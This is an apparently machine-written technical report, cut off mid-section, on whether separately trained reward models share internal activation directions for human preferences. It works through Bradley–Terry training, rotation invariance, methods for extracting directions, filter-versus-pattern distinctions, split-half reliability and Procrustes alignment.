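# Do different reward models share the same internal directions for human preferences?

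## Reward models, activation directions and what it means to share one

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score predicting how much people will like the answer. Developers fit reward models to records of human choices between pairs of answers. They then use the scores in place of human judgments, either to pick the best of several candidate answers or to guide reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a chatbot so that its answers score higher. Many reward models now exist, built from different language models and fitted to different people's choices. Two of them may well give similar scores to the same answers, but that doesn't establish whether the internal vectors of numbers from which they compute those scores are also similar.

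### From pairs of answers to a score

Work starts from a base model, a pretrained or instruction-tuned language model whose normal output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the one structural change: the developers took off the final layer, which produces those probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. This new layer is the reward head. In the usual design, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, the whole text goes through the model and the head acts on the vector that the last layer produces at the last token:

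score = w·h + b

Here h is that vector, w is a learned vector of the same length, and b is a constant.

The training data consist of prompts, each with two answers and a mark for the one an annotator preferred. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, for instance, started from the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA and made one pass through their data, which included about 46,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 45,000 for harmlessness. To connect scores with choices, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item a hidden strength and treats each choice as a noisy sign of which strength is greater. With e^r as the strength of an answer whose score is r, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

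P(1 over 2) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the prompt asks how long to boil an egg. The first answer gives seven minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a firm one, and the second says only that it depends on the egg. The reward model scores them 2.1 and 0.9. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that 77 people in 100 would pick the first answer. If the annotator picked the first, the loss is 0.26 and training widens the score gap slightly. If the annotator picked the second, the loss is 1.46 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient more than three times as large.

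The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it at 77%. A model could even add a different constant for each prompt without changing the loss, because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. Raw scores from two reward models are therefore not on a common scale. Nadaf (2026) compared two public models in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the internals of reward models. The gap between preferred and rejected answers was 4.5 to 9.4 points for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the kind of question, and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which combines 19 separate objectives into its score.

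This report compares reward models that give a whole answer a single score. The term "reward model" is also used for outcome reward models, which predict whether a solution is correct, process reward models, which predict whether each step is correct, and generative reward models, which write out a verdict in words.

### Activations and directions

Between the text and the score lies a stack of layers, 32 of them in each of Nadaf's two models. At every layer, each token has its own vector of numbers, the activation, and in Skywork's case it has 4,096 entries. A layer does not start afresh. It adds something to the activation that reaches it, so the final h is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added since. Because the head is linear, the score splits into the same sum, one term per contribution. (Strictly, a normalising step just before the head has to count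 as part of the head.)

An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 axes, but two axes are enough for an example. Suppose the two answers about eggs have final activations (3, 1) and (1, 1), with w = (0.6, 0.3) and b = 0. Their scores are 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.1 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.9, as before. Only movement along w changes the head's score, so shifting either point by (1, −2), which is at right angles to w, leaves its score unchanged.

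The score has a direction by construction. Under the linear representation hypothesis, other properties of a text have directions too. For example, the activations of polite texts would differ from those of rude ones by roughly the same vector, whatever the texts are about. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that this is a family of hypotheses, because "direction" can refer to different mathematical objects. An activation direction is a displacement, which can be added to an activation. A readout is a vector used to take a dot product with an activation, as the head does with w. Both are stored as lists of 4,096 numbers, so they are easy to confuse, but they behave differently when the coordinates change. If every activation h becomes Ah, for some invertible matrix A, a displacement v becomes Av, while a readout w must become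 (A⁻¹)ᵀw to keep giving the same values. These two rules are the same if A is a rotation, but not if it is a stretch.

Some evidence suggests that the idea fits reward models. Nadaf computed directions for six concepts from contrasting examples, added multiples of each to the activations and recorded the score. In Skywork, the score changed linearly with the amount added, and each unit of the "agreement" direction raised it by 1.00. In ArmoRM, each unit of the same concept raised it by 0.0034. Much of that gap comes from ArmoRM's smaller unit, but the cosine between the concept direction and the head, which does not depend on units, was also far lower in ArmoRM (0.07) than in Skywork (0.34). Some properties also don't fit on one line. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models represent days of the week and months as circles, which need two dimensions.

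### Why the coordinates of two models do not match

Outside special cases, the cosine between directions from two reward models is meaningless, because rotating a model's activations and head together can change the cosine without changing any score. Turn the two-dimensional example a quarter of a circle anticlockwise, so that every point (x, y) moves to (−y, x). The activations become (−1, 3) and (−1, 1), and the head becomes (−0.3, 0.6). The scores are 0.3 + 1.8 = 2.1 and 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, the same as before, and the two models' scores also match on every other text. Yet the dot product of the original and turned heads is 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0, so their cosine is 0, as it is for any perpendicular directions. After a half turn, the cosine would be −1 and the scores would still match.

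Real transformers have this freedom too. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT*, which introduces a method for compressing models. Any rotation or reflection can be applied to the initial token vectors and to whatever each layer adds, then undone at the entrance to each layer and at the output head, so every layer receives the same input as before. The normalisation between layers doesn't interfere, because it divides an activation by its length, which rotations and reflections don't change. The proof covers networks with this kind of normalisation (RMSNorm), and Ashkboos and colleagues show how to convert those with the older LayerNorm. A reward head is an output head with one column, so the same argument applies to reward models.

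Rescaling can also change the activations without changing any score. Many transformers multiply each coordinate by a learned factor just before the head, so doubling one factor and halving the matching entry of w cancel out. Unlike rotation, this changes the angles between activation directions at that point.

Two reward models trained from the same base model start with the same activation coordinates, and light fine-tuning may change these only slightly. If the base models differ, the axes of one model's activation space have no built-in correspondence to the other's, and the two spaces may not even have the same number of dimensions. Comparing them then requires either quantities that rotation doesn't change or a fitted map between the two spaces.

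### Four things "shared" could mean

Suppose someone reports that two reward models share their representation of human preferences. The report could be any of four claims.

- Score agreement: the two models give the same texts the same scores, leaving aside differences of level and scale.
- Shared decodability: a linear readout can recover the same properties from the activations of both. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) works in this sense, with a benchmark that tests whether simple classifiers can read six dimensions of preference from a reward model's activations.
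- Shared arrangement: the directions lie in the same way relative to one another. If helpfulness and harmlessness stand at 80 degrees in one model, they stand at about 80 degrees in the other, and so on for every pair.
- Transfer: a direction from one model, carried across by some mapping, does the same work in the other. Adding it moves the score by a comparable amount, or reading along it picks out the same property.

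Score agreement is by far the easiest to check because it requires no access to either model's internals. But it doesn't imply any of the others, as an example with just two coordinates shows.

Decodability fails if the models keep different information beyond what the score needs. Suppose one model's final activation holds an answer's quality in its first coordinate and its politeness in the second, while the other model's holds quality and length. Both heads are (1, 0), so they read only quality and the scores match on every text. But only the first model's activations reveal politeness, assuming it can't be inferred from quality alone. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that agreement on a task requires only that both models preserve the information the task needs, and each can discard different parts of the rest.

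Two reward models can give the same correct scores and still arrange their directions differently. Suppose the correct score is the sum of an answer's helpfulness and its harmlessness. In the first model, a unit of helpfulness moves the activation by (1, 0), a unit of harmlessness moves it by (0, 1), and the head is (1, 1). In the second, the displacements are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the head is (1, 1/3). A unit of either quality adds exactly 1 to the score in both models, and both qualities can be decoded perfectly from either model's activations. But the two directions are 90 degrees apart in the first model and about 37 degrees apart in the second, so no rotation can map one pair onto the other.

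Transfer can fail even when the two models' activations are identical. Suppose every text produces an activation with two equal coordinates, (t, t), in both models, and that one model's head is (1, 0) and the other's is (0, 1). Both heads score every text as t. Adding the direction (1, 0) to an activation raises the first model's score by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged. The heads agree on every text because they agree whenever the two coordinates are equal. Adding a direction can make the coordinates unequal, which no text does.

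These are toy constructions, and training may never produce anything like them. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives all the optimal solutions for a network with two linear layers, where exact answers are possible. The hidden activations can vary widely across these solutions. In one demonstration, the activations for a set of items trace the outline of an elephant while the output stays optimal. The output weights are also arbitrary along any direction the hidden activations do not occupy, which is what makes the transfer example possible. Among solutions with the smallest possible weights, however, the pattern of similarities between items is unique, and the hidden activations can differ only by rotations and reflections. Networks that must withstand noise in their own parameters also need task-specific representations, whereas robustness to noisy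 inputs and low error on new data impose no such requirement. Internal agreement between two models, where it exists, may therefore reflect training pressures that their scores do not show.

Matching outputs constrain activations more tightly in language models that keep their original output layer. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known theorem: if two such models give identical probabilities to every next token after every text, their final activations must match up to an invertible linear map, provided the output vectors span the whole space. That takes more possible outputs than dimensions, which GPT-2 has, with some 50,000 tokens against dimensions in the thousands. *All or None* (2024) adds that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties then hold either in all models with the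 same next-token probabilities or in none. A reward model has one output and thousands of dimensions, so it falls far short of the spanning condition, and matching scores put almost no constraint on h. Even for ordinary language models, the guarantee depends on the probabilities being identical. Nielsen and colleagues also prove that two models can come arbitrarily close in their probabilities, by the usual measure, and still have activations that no linear map relates.

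Inferring different activations from different outputs is a little more reliable. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that when two models' outputs differ, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. That exception can apply to reward models, because two heads on top of the same activations can rank the same answers in opposite orders.

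### What hangs on the answer

Whether reward models share directions matters in practice for ensembles, which are groups of reward models whose scores developers average in the hope that individual mistakes cancel. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives the variance of the averaged error as V × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J), where J is the number of models, V is the error variance of each model and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With five models, the variance is 0.2V if their errors are uncorrelated but 0.68V if the correlation is 0.6, about what one and a half independent models would give. At that correlation, adding more models can't reduce the variance below 0.6V. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) had already found that reward models from the same pretraining run overrate the same answers.

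Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot distinguish an error common to all the models from a real difference in quality. Models that make the same mistake will show little disagreement. This is a reason to examine the models' internals, but a direction they share might reflect either a shared mistake or a shared correct judgement, and telling the two apart requires an outside check on quality.

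An auditor who finds that a "verbosity" direction raises the score in one reward model may want to warn users of other models, but the warning is correct only if the effect transfers. It might not, even between related models. When Nadaf added each model's own verbosity direction, Skywork's score rose and ArmoRM's fell slightly, although both models come from the Llama 3 family.

The most important question is whether a common representation of human preferences exists at all, since people don't all want the same thing. Cheng and colleagues built a data set in which the same question has a different preferred answer for academic, business, entertainment and literary purposes, using ChatGPT to play the practitioners. Reward models for two of those fields have to disagree in their scores. But they could represent the same qualities along similarly arranged directions and weight them differently,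 which would still be a common representation.

How much such a finding would mean depends on what counts as the same, a point Yao and colleagues make about claims of convergence between models in general. If any invertible linear map is allowed, practically any two models match once the activations have at least as many dimensions as the test has texts. Requiring all distances to agree exactly is so strict that models of different widths and training will generally fail. Most existing comparisons use a standard between these two, treating activations as the same if they differ only in position, orientation and overall size.

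## Choosing the direction to compare in each model

An analyst comparing two reward models' directions must first choose one in each model. The four main methods are to take the reward head itself, to average the activation differences between preferred and rejected answers, to train a linear classifier for one quality, and to break the activations into many learned features and keep those that the head weights most. These methods can give very different directions within a single model, so a low cosine similarity between two models may reflect only the choice of method.

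### Four ways to get a direction

The reward head provides a readout vector, w, which comes directly from the model's weights and requires no texts. Nadaf treats w as the natural axis for every question about a reward model's internals, because the model's construction fixes it and leaves the analyst no choice to make. (Many heads come after a learned rescaling. If the activations are taken from before that step, w has to be multiplied by the same factors.) However, w only determines how the last activation becomes a score. It doesn't show how the activations of good and bad answers differ, and the training data leave part of it undetermined.

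The mean activation difference needs a set of n pairs. The analyst runs both answers of each pair through the model, after the same prompt, and averages the gaps between their activations:

d = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ,preferred − hᵢ,rejected)

The output, d, is an activation direction. At the final layer, w·d equals the model's average score gap on those pairs, because the score is linear in h. So if the model scores the preferred answers higher on average, the angle between d and w can be anything below 90 degrees.

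The direction d includes everything that separates preferred from rejected answers, such as length, whether or not the score depends on it. It can also separate two groups of texts perfectly and still fail to change behaviour as intended. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the small language model Gemma 2-2B-it 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. The mean difference between the two groups of activations distinguished them without error. Adding this difference to the activations was meant to make the model decline to answer, but the model made up more answers.

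Adding a mean-difference direction to a model also changes its behaviour more reliably when the individual differences point the same way. Braun (2026) found this across 36 data sets of chatbot behaviour in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Seven styles of prompt gave distinct directions for the same behaviour, but these worked about equally well.

A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations. Its inputs are activations with labels for one quality, for example texts marked polite or rude, and logistic regression looks for the vector v and constant c that make

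P(polite) = σ(v·h + c)

fit the labels best. The output v is a readout, like w. Its main failure is that very different vectors can do the job equally well. Galeone and colleagues built a second direction from the output-layer weights of cautious and confident opening words. It separated invented from real things almost perfectly, as the mean difference did, yet the cosine between the two was 0.11, an angle of about 83 degrees.

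Probes and mean differences often give similar directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two methods in a Llama and a Qwen model. The average cosine between their directions was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen for compassion, and 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty. The lowest value, for honesty in Qwen, came where the two classes overlapped most. In that case, logistic regression gains accuracy by turning away from the line between the class averages. A probe can also find information that has little to do with the model's judgements. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites earlier work in which the values that probes found in a language model correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.3 with the model's own ratings of the corresponding actions.

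A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

Each dᵢ is a dictionary direction, and fᵢ is how strongly it is present, which is zero for most entries on any given text. Substituting this expression into the score formula gives each feature a weight of w·dᵢ, and Nadaf's library ranks features by that weight. A language model can often describe a feature from the texts where it is active.

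This ranking can place a feature near the top even if it is almost never active, or is equally active in both answers. A feature's contribution to the average score gap is w·dᵢ times the average difference in fᵢ between preferred and rejected answers. Also, w·dᵢ gives a feature's exact effect on the score only if the dictionary is trained on the activation that the head receives. For a dictionary trained on an earlier layer, it leaves out the effect of the remaining layers.

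In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained their dictionary at a layer three-quarters of the way through a reward model and ranked its 16,384 features without using w. They scored each feature as (F⁺ − F⁻)/(F⁺ + F⁻ + C), where F⁺ and F⁻ are its total activity on preferred and rejected answers, and the constant C keeps rarely active features from ranking high. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead cut the model off at its middle layer and trained a new head directly on the features. This gives an exact weight for each feature, but the weights belong to a new reward model, not the original.

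Dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. In early experiments on small language models tuned by reinforcement learning, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained two dictionaries of different sizes for each model and kept only the features that appeared in both. Comparing two reward models requires at least as much care, since a feature found in only one dictionary may reflect that dictionary more than the model.

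### Readouts and patterns

Much of the disagreement between these methods comes from the difference between a readout and an activation direction. Neuroscientists encountered the same difference when they interpreted classifiers of brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, point out that a classifier's weights both pick up the signal and cancel whatever interferes with it. A measuring channel can therefore get a large weight even if it contains no signal.

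They also show how to get from one to the other. Suppose a readout w gives the score s = w·h, and look for the vector a that best describes how activations change with the score:

h = a·s + remainder, with the remainder uncorrelated with s

(Constants are left out.) Taking the covariance of both sides with s gives Cov(h, s) = a·Var(s). Since s = w·h, Cov(h, s) is Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. So

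a = Σw / Var(s)

and the direction of a is that of Σw. Haufe and colleagues call w a filter and a an activation pattern. The two have the same direction only in special cases, for example when the coordinates of h are uncorrelated and vary equally.

Two dimensions are enough for a large gap. Let q be an answer's quality and l its length, uncorrelated and each with variance 1. Suppose the activation is (q + 3l, l). The head w = (1, −3) then gives q + 3l − 3l = q, a perfect score for quality. The covariance matrix has rows (10, 3) and (3, 1), so

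Σw = (10 − 9, 3 − 3) = (1, 0).

A better answer of the same length moves the activation along (1, 0), which is about 72 degrees from the head's weight vector, (1, −3). The second coordinate contains only length, but its weight is larger in magnitude because it has to cancel the length in the first coordinate.

The mean difference, d, can differ from both the pattern and the head. If preferred answers are better than rejected ones by 1 and the same length, d is (1, 0), which matches the pattern. If they are better by 1 and also longer by 1, d is (4, 1), which is 14 degrees from the pattern and 86 degrees from the head. The average score gap is 1 in both cases.

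*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows exactly how patterns relate to mean differences. Replacing the score s in the derivation with a yes-or-no label turns the pattern into the difference between the two class averages. So the mean difference is the pattern of the human label, while Σw is the pattern of the model's own score. The two differ when the model disagrees with people, or when the labels correlate with something the score ignores, such as length.

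Real reward models also have a sizeable gap between the mean difference and the head. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) reports enough measurements of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B to estimate the gap for 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice. The mean difference, taken from harmful answers to sound ones, extends about 37 units along the head, and the reported lengths and angles put its total length between about 53 and 70 units. The angle between the mean difference and the head is therefore roughly 45 to 58 degrees. The two directions are much closer than random directions in 4,096 dimensions would be, but they are far from the same.

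Patterns are easier to compare between models than readouts are. When a change of coordinates takes h to Ah, a readout w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw and Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, so the pattern Σw becomes AΣw. This is how a displacement changes, so a map fitted to activations can be applied directly to patterns, but not to heads and probes, which are readouts. Comparing one model's head with another's mean difference mixes a readout with a displacement, and could give a low cosine even for two copies of the same model.

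### What training leaves undetermined in the head

The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the head only through w·(h_preferred − h_rejected). Take any vector u that is at right angles to every such difference in the training data. Then

(w + u)·(h_preferred − h_rejected) = w·(h_preferred − h_rejected)

for every pair, so replacing w with w + u changes no predicted preference and leaves the loss as it was. If u is also at right angles to w and twice as long, the new head is 63 degrees away from the old one. With 1,000 pairs and 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,096 independent directions are free in this way. A set of 80,000 pairs, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, may leave none that is exactly free. But if the differences hardly vary along some directions, large changes to w along them still cost almost nothing.

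Patterns also solve this problem, provided the analyst computes Σ from the differences within pairs. Then Σu = 0, so w and w + u have the same pattern. If the analyst computes Σ from all activations instead, the two patterns may differ, because activations may vary along u from one prompt to the next even if the two answers to a prompt never differ along it.

Training may also leave the head close to where it started. Puri and Prakash took two finished reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, and trained them further on 1,000 pairs in which they had marked the harmful answer as preferred. The share of new pairs in which the harmful answer scored higher rose from 0% to between 88% and 98%. Yet the head turned by less than half a degree, even in training that could change every entry. The activations changed instead. In the Llama model, the angle between the activations of sound and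 harmful answers shrank from 27.6 to about 4 degrees, and their order along the head reversed.

The training schedule explains part of this. The kind of optimiser they used changes each entry of the head by at most roughly the learning rate in one step. The learning rate peaks at 0.00001 and declines towards zero, so over 63 steps the head can turn by little more than one degree. Puri and Prakash warn that the result may depend on their learning rate and on making a single pass through the data. The result also concerns heads that earlier training had already fitted.

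A new reward model usually starts with a head of small random weights, w. If w barely changes during training, the rest of the model has to adapt to it. The gradients push the preferred answer's final activation along w and the rejected answer's along −w, so training tends to separate the two along whatever direction w has. Two reward models with the same base and data but different random heads could then end up with nearly perpendicular heads, and with final-layer mean differences drawn towards those heads. A few layers earlier, they might still tell good answers from bad in the same way. Comparing the heads directly would find no agreement because of their random starting values. It is therefore worth measuring how far a random head moves in full-scale training before interpreting such a comparison, which only requires saving the head at the start of training.

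A theoretical result shows that the layers before a random readout can still find a true direction. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) analyse a reward that depends on a single hidden direction θ, so that r(x) = g(θ·x). Their network has one layer of neurons and a readout that starts with random signs and stays fixed while the neurons learn. They prove that, with high probability, a constant fraction of the neurons reach a cosine of at least 1 − ε with θ, for a chosen accuracy ε. Once the neurons have begun to align with θ, the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to d/ε², where d is the number of input dimensions.

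The proof assumes standard Gaussian inputs, a polynomial g with an upper limit, bounded label noise and a technical condition on the neurons' activation function. Training weights each sample with label y by e^(y/β), and the temperature β must stay above a threshold that doesn't grow with d. If all this holds, separate training runs must agree, because two neurons that each have a cosine of at least 0.95 with θ have a cosine of at least 0.80 with each other.

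The theorem relies heavily on the Gaussian assumption. Standard Gaussian inputs have the identity matrix as their covariance, so readout and pattern coincide. The inputs also vary equally in every direction, so no u is free. Both networks also receive their inputs in the same coordinates. Activations in real reward models have none of these properties. The network in the proof also learns from numerical labels, whereas reward models learn from comparisons. The theorem makes it plausible that separate models could find the same direction, but we can't use it to predict that two given reward models have done so.

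### Heads with several objectives

Some reward models have no single w. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, multidimensional models take the activations of an existing reward model and fit a regression layer to human ratings of several qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity. A weighted sum then combines the results into one score. In ArmoRM, a gating network sets the weights of the 19 objectives anew for each prompt. With weights gₖ and objective directions wₖ, the score is

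g₁(w₁·h) + … + g₁₉(w₁₉·h) = (g₁w₁ + … + g₁₉w₁₉)·h

so the effective head depends on the prompt. Suppose there were just two objectives, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). For a programming question the gate might give them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and for a medical question 0.1 and 0.9. The effective heads would be 77 degrees apart.

By default, Nadaf's library uses the plain mean of the 19 directions, which in the example would be 39 degrees from the effective head for either question. An average weighted by the gate's outputs on the texts under study would be closer to what the model computes. When comparing two models, the separate directions are even more informative, because one can compare helpfulness in one model with helpfulness in the other. Few reward models have named directions like these, however, so one will usually have to use probes or mean differences to find directions for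 the same qualities in the other model.

### Which layer and which token

The head applies only to the last layer's activation, but the other methods work at any layer. To find where a preference forms, Nadaf took the dot product of w with the activation at each layer and recorded where the gap between preferred and rejected answers first reached half its final size. On average, this happened 90% to 93% of the way through Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the kind of question, and 64% to 78% of the way through ArmoRM. The same relative depth may therefore correspond to different stages of the computation in different models.

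These depths are approximate, because using w at an earlier layer assumes that the later layers don't change those coordinates. Nadaf also found that how much a component adds along w did not predict how much the score changed when he swapped that component's output between the two answers. With a probe, Galeone and colleagues could separate invented from real things perfectly from layer 5 of 26 onwards in Gemma 2-2B-it, but a quality that a probe can find that early may play little part in the final output. A sensible design computes directions at several depths and reports all of them, because choosing the pair of layers with the highest agreement afterwards would favour chance matches.

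The last token is the natural place to measure, because in the final layer the score depends on it alone. Some researchers instead average over all the answer's tokens, which can give a quite different result. In the Llama model that Puri and Prakash retrained, the angle between sound and harmful answers fell from 27.6 to about 4 degrees at the last token, but only from 28.8 to between 22 and 24 degrees when averaged over tokens. At earlier layers the choice is less clear, because information stored at other tokens can still reach the last one through the attention layers.

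### Measuring reliability on split halves

Any direction estimated from a sample of texts contains noise, which lowers the measured agreement between models even if their true directions are identical. To measure this noise, one can split the pairs randomly into two halves, keeping all pairs with the same prompt together, and compute the cosine r between the directions estimated from each half. Averaging r over many random splits gives a stable value.

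*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used such a check in a study of how language models handle stored information. Directions from two random halves of the same condition had a cosine of 0.942, so even two conditions with the same underlying direction would not be expected to score much higher. The cosine between directions from two different conditions was 0.21 lower, a larger gap than noise within one condition could explain.

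A simple model shows how noise carries over into a comparison. Let S be the squared length of the true mean difference and N the expected squared length of the noise when the analyst uses all pairs. Each half has twice that noise. In thousands of dimensions, independent noise is nearly at right angles to the true direction and to other noise, so

r ≈ S / (S + 2N).

The reliability of the full estimate is R = S / (S + N), which works out as 2r / (1 + r). The cosine between models A and B, in matched coordinates, is then approximately

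observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(R_A × R_B).

Suppose the true cosine is 0.80 and the split halves agree at 0.60 in one model and 0.50 in the other. The reliabilities are then 0.75 and 0.67, and the observed cosine will be about 0.57. Dividing 0.57 by 0.71, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, recovers the true value. The correction is unstable when reliability is low because it divides one small, uncertain number by another.

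The number of pairs needed depends on how much the differences vary from pair to pair. If the true mean difference is a tenth as long as a typical individual difference, 200 pairs give a split-half cosine of about 0.50, and 2,000 pairs give 0.91. The mean difference may well be small in practice. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that neuron activations in small reward models typically differed by only 0.002 to 0.008 between chosen and rejected answers. We can't tell from these gaps how noisy a mean difference would be without also knowing how much the activations usually vary, but we can tell from a split-half cosine.

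The procedure suits mean differences and probes, which an analyst can recompute in minutes. For a head, the analyst has to retrain on each half of the preference data, because new texts don't change w. For Σw, splitting the texts tests only the estimate of Σ, so it overstates the reliability. For sparse autoencoders, the analyst has to train a dictionary on each half and match features across the two dictionaries.

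Comparing split halves also detects only random error. If preferred answers are longer in nearly every pair, both halves will produce the same mixture of quality and length, with a cosine close to 1. If both models' directions are estimated from the same texts, their sampling errors will be correlated. For example, if the preferred answers in the sample happen to be unusually polite, both estimates will tilt towards politeness and the models will look more alike than they are. Estimating model A's direction on one half of the texts and model B's on the other removes this shared error.

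## Mapping one model's activation space onto another's

Directions in two different reward models are lists of numbers in unrelated coordinates. Measuring the angle between them requires first fitting a map from one activation space to the other, using both models' activations on the same texts. The usual map is a rotation, and an exact formula gives the best-fitting one. But with too few texts, most of the rotation is arbitrary. If the map can also stretch the space, the angle between the two models' reward heads is little more than the correlation between the models' scores.

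### Matching activations text by text

To map one model's activation space onto another's, we run the same n texts, each a prompt with an answer, through both models. Model A's activations form the rows of a matrix X, and model B's form the rows of Y. Row i must come from the same text in both, because this pairing is all that connects the two spaces. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the pairing matters. Its method, RoSh, rotates a language model's activations for claims in other languages to match those for the same claims in English, so that the model judges them better. Across eight models, the correction raised the chance that a true claim scored above a false one from 0.820 to 0.853. Fitting the rotation to wrongly paired claims lowered it to 0.621.

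Models with different tokenizers split the same text into different pieces, so their activations can't be matched token by token. Using one vector per text avoids the problem. For reward models, the obvious choice is again the activation at the last token. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) tested three other choices on small language models that had each learned a single language. It compared the models' activations for translated sentences, using a similarity score from 0 to 1 that rotation doesn't affect. Averaging over tokens with more weight on later ones gave 0.76, a plain average gave 0.70, and matching individual words gave 0.36. Randomly paired sentences scored 0.18, 0.15 and 0.03.

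A faulty tokenizer can also ruin the match without any error message. In Ahmad and colleagues' first runs, the tokenizer for DeepSeek-67B dropped all non-Latin script, so every Chinese, Arabic and Russian prompt was empty. They now convert each prompt to tokens and back, and require the result to match the original text.

Before fitting, the analyst subtracts the average row from each matrix. The full map is then

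h_B ≈ (h_A − μ_A)R + μ_B

where μ_A and μ_B are the two averages and activations are rows. The averages cancel in any difference between two activations, so only R matters for directions. Without centring, the fit may go mostly into lining up the two averages, if these are long compared with the spread around them.

The analyst can also divide each matrix by its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This makes the misfit comparable across pairs of models without changing the best rotation. Rescaling columns separately changes the best rotation, because columns with large values influence the fit most.

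### The best rotation

Suppose for now that both models have d dimensions. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix R, with RᵀR = I, that minimises ‖XR − Y‖², the sum of squared entries of XR − Y. Such a matrix is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Since it preserves lengths, ‖XR‖ = ‖X‖, and expanding the square gives

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the task is to make tr(RᵀXᵀY) as large as possible.

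The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with entries σ₁, σ₂, … that are never negative. (Textbooks usually write Σ for S, but Σ already stands for the covariance matrix.) Substituting this and reordering the factors, which the trace allows, gives

tr(RᵀUSVᵀ) = tr(S·VᵀRᵀU) = σ₁Z₁₁ + σ₂Z₂₂ + … + σ_dZ_dd, where Z = VᵀRᵀU.

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when every Zᵢᵢ equals 1, which makes Z the identity matrix. Solving VᵀRᵀU = I gives

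R = UVᵀ

and the smallest possible misfit is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(σ₁ + … + σ_d). After centring and scaling, this misfit also measures how far apart two clouds are in shape.

Suppose, for example, that four texts have the centred activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in model A, and (0, 2), (0, −2), (−2, 0) and (2, 0) in model B. Then XᵀY has the rows (0, 8) and (−4, 0). Its singular values are 8 and 4, U is the identity, and Vᵀ has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). R is therefore equal to Vᵀ, which is a quarter turn anticlockwise. It maps (2, 0) to (0, 2), which matches model B, but it maps (0, 1) to (−1, 0), while the corresponding activation in model B is (−2, 0). The misfit is 10 + 16 − 2 × 12 = 2, and the last two texts contribute 1 each.

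### Models of different widths

The formula requires matrices of equal width, but Llama-3B, for example, has 3,072 dimensions and Gemma-9B has 3,584. One solution is to add columns of zeros to the narrower matrix. R can then place the narrower model's activations anywhere in the wider space without distorting them. The misfit can also be computed without padding, because the sum of singular values is defined for matrices of unequal width, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* notes.

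The alternative is to reduce both models' activations to the same number of principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), which compares populations of neurons, combines the two methods by keeping the top 15 components of each population and padding with zeros if a population has fewer.

Reducing activations to their top principal components can discard value directions, because a reward head may rely on directions along which activations hardly vary. In the earlier example of a head that cancels out length, the activations are (q + 3l, l) for quality q and length l, and the head is (1, −3). The first principal component accounts for 99% of the variance in the activations but only 8% of the variance in the score. Before comparing reduced models, an analyst should therefore check how much of each score the retained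 components reproduce.

### What too few texts leave open

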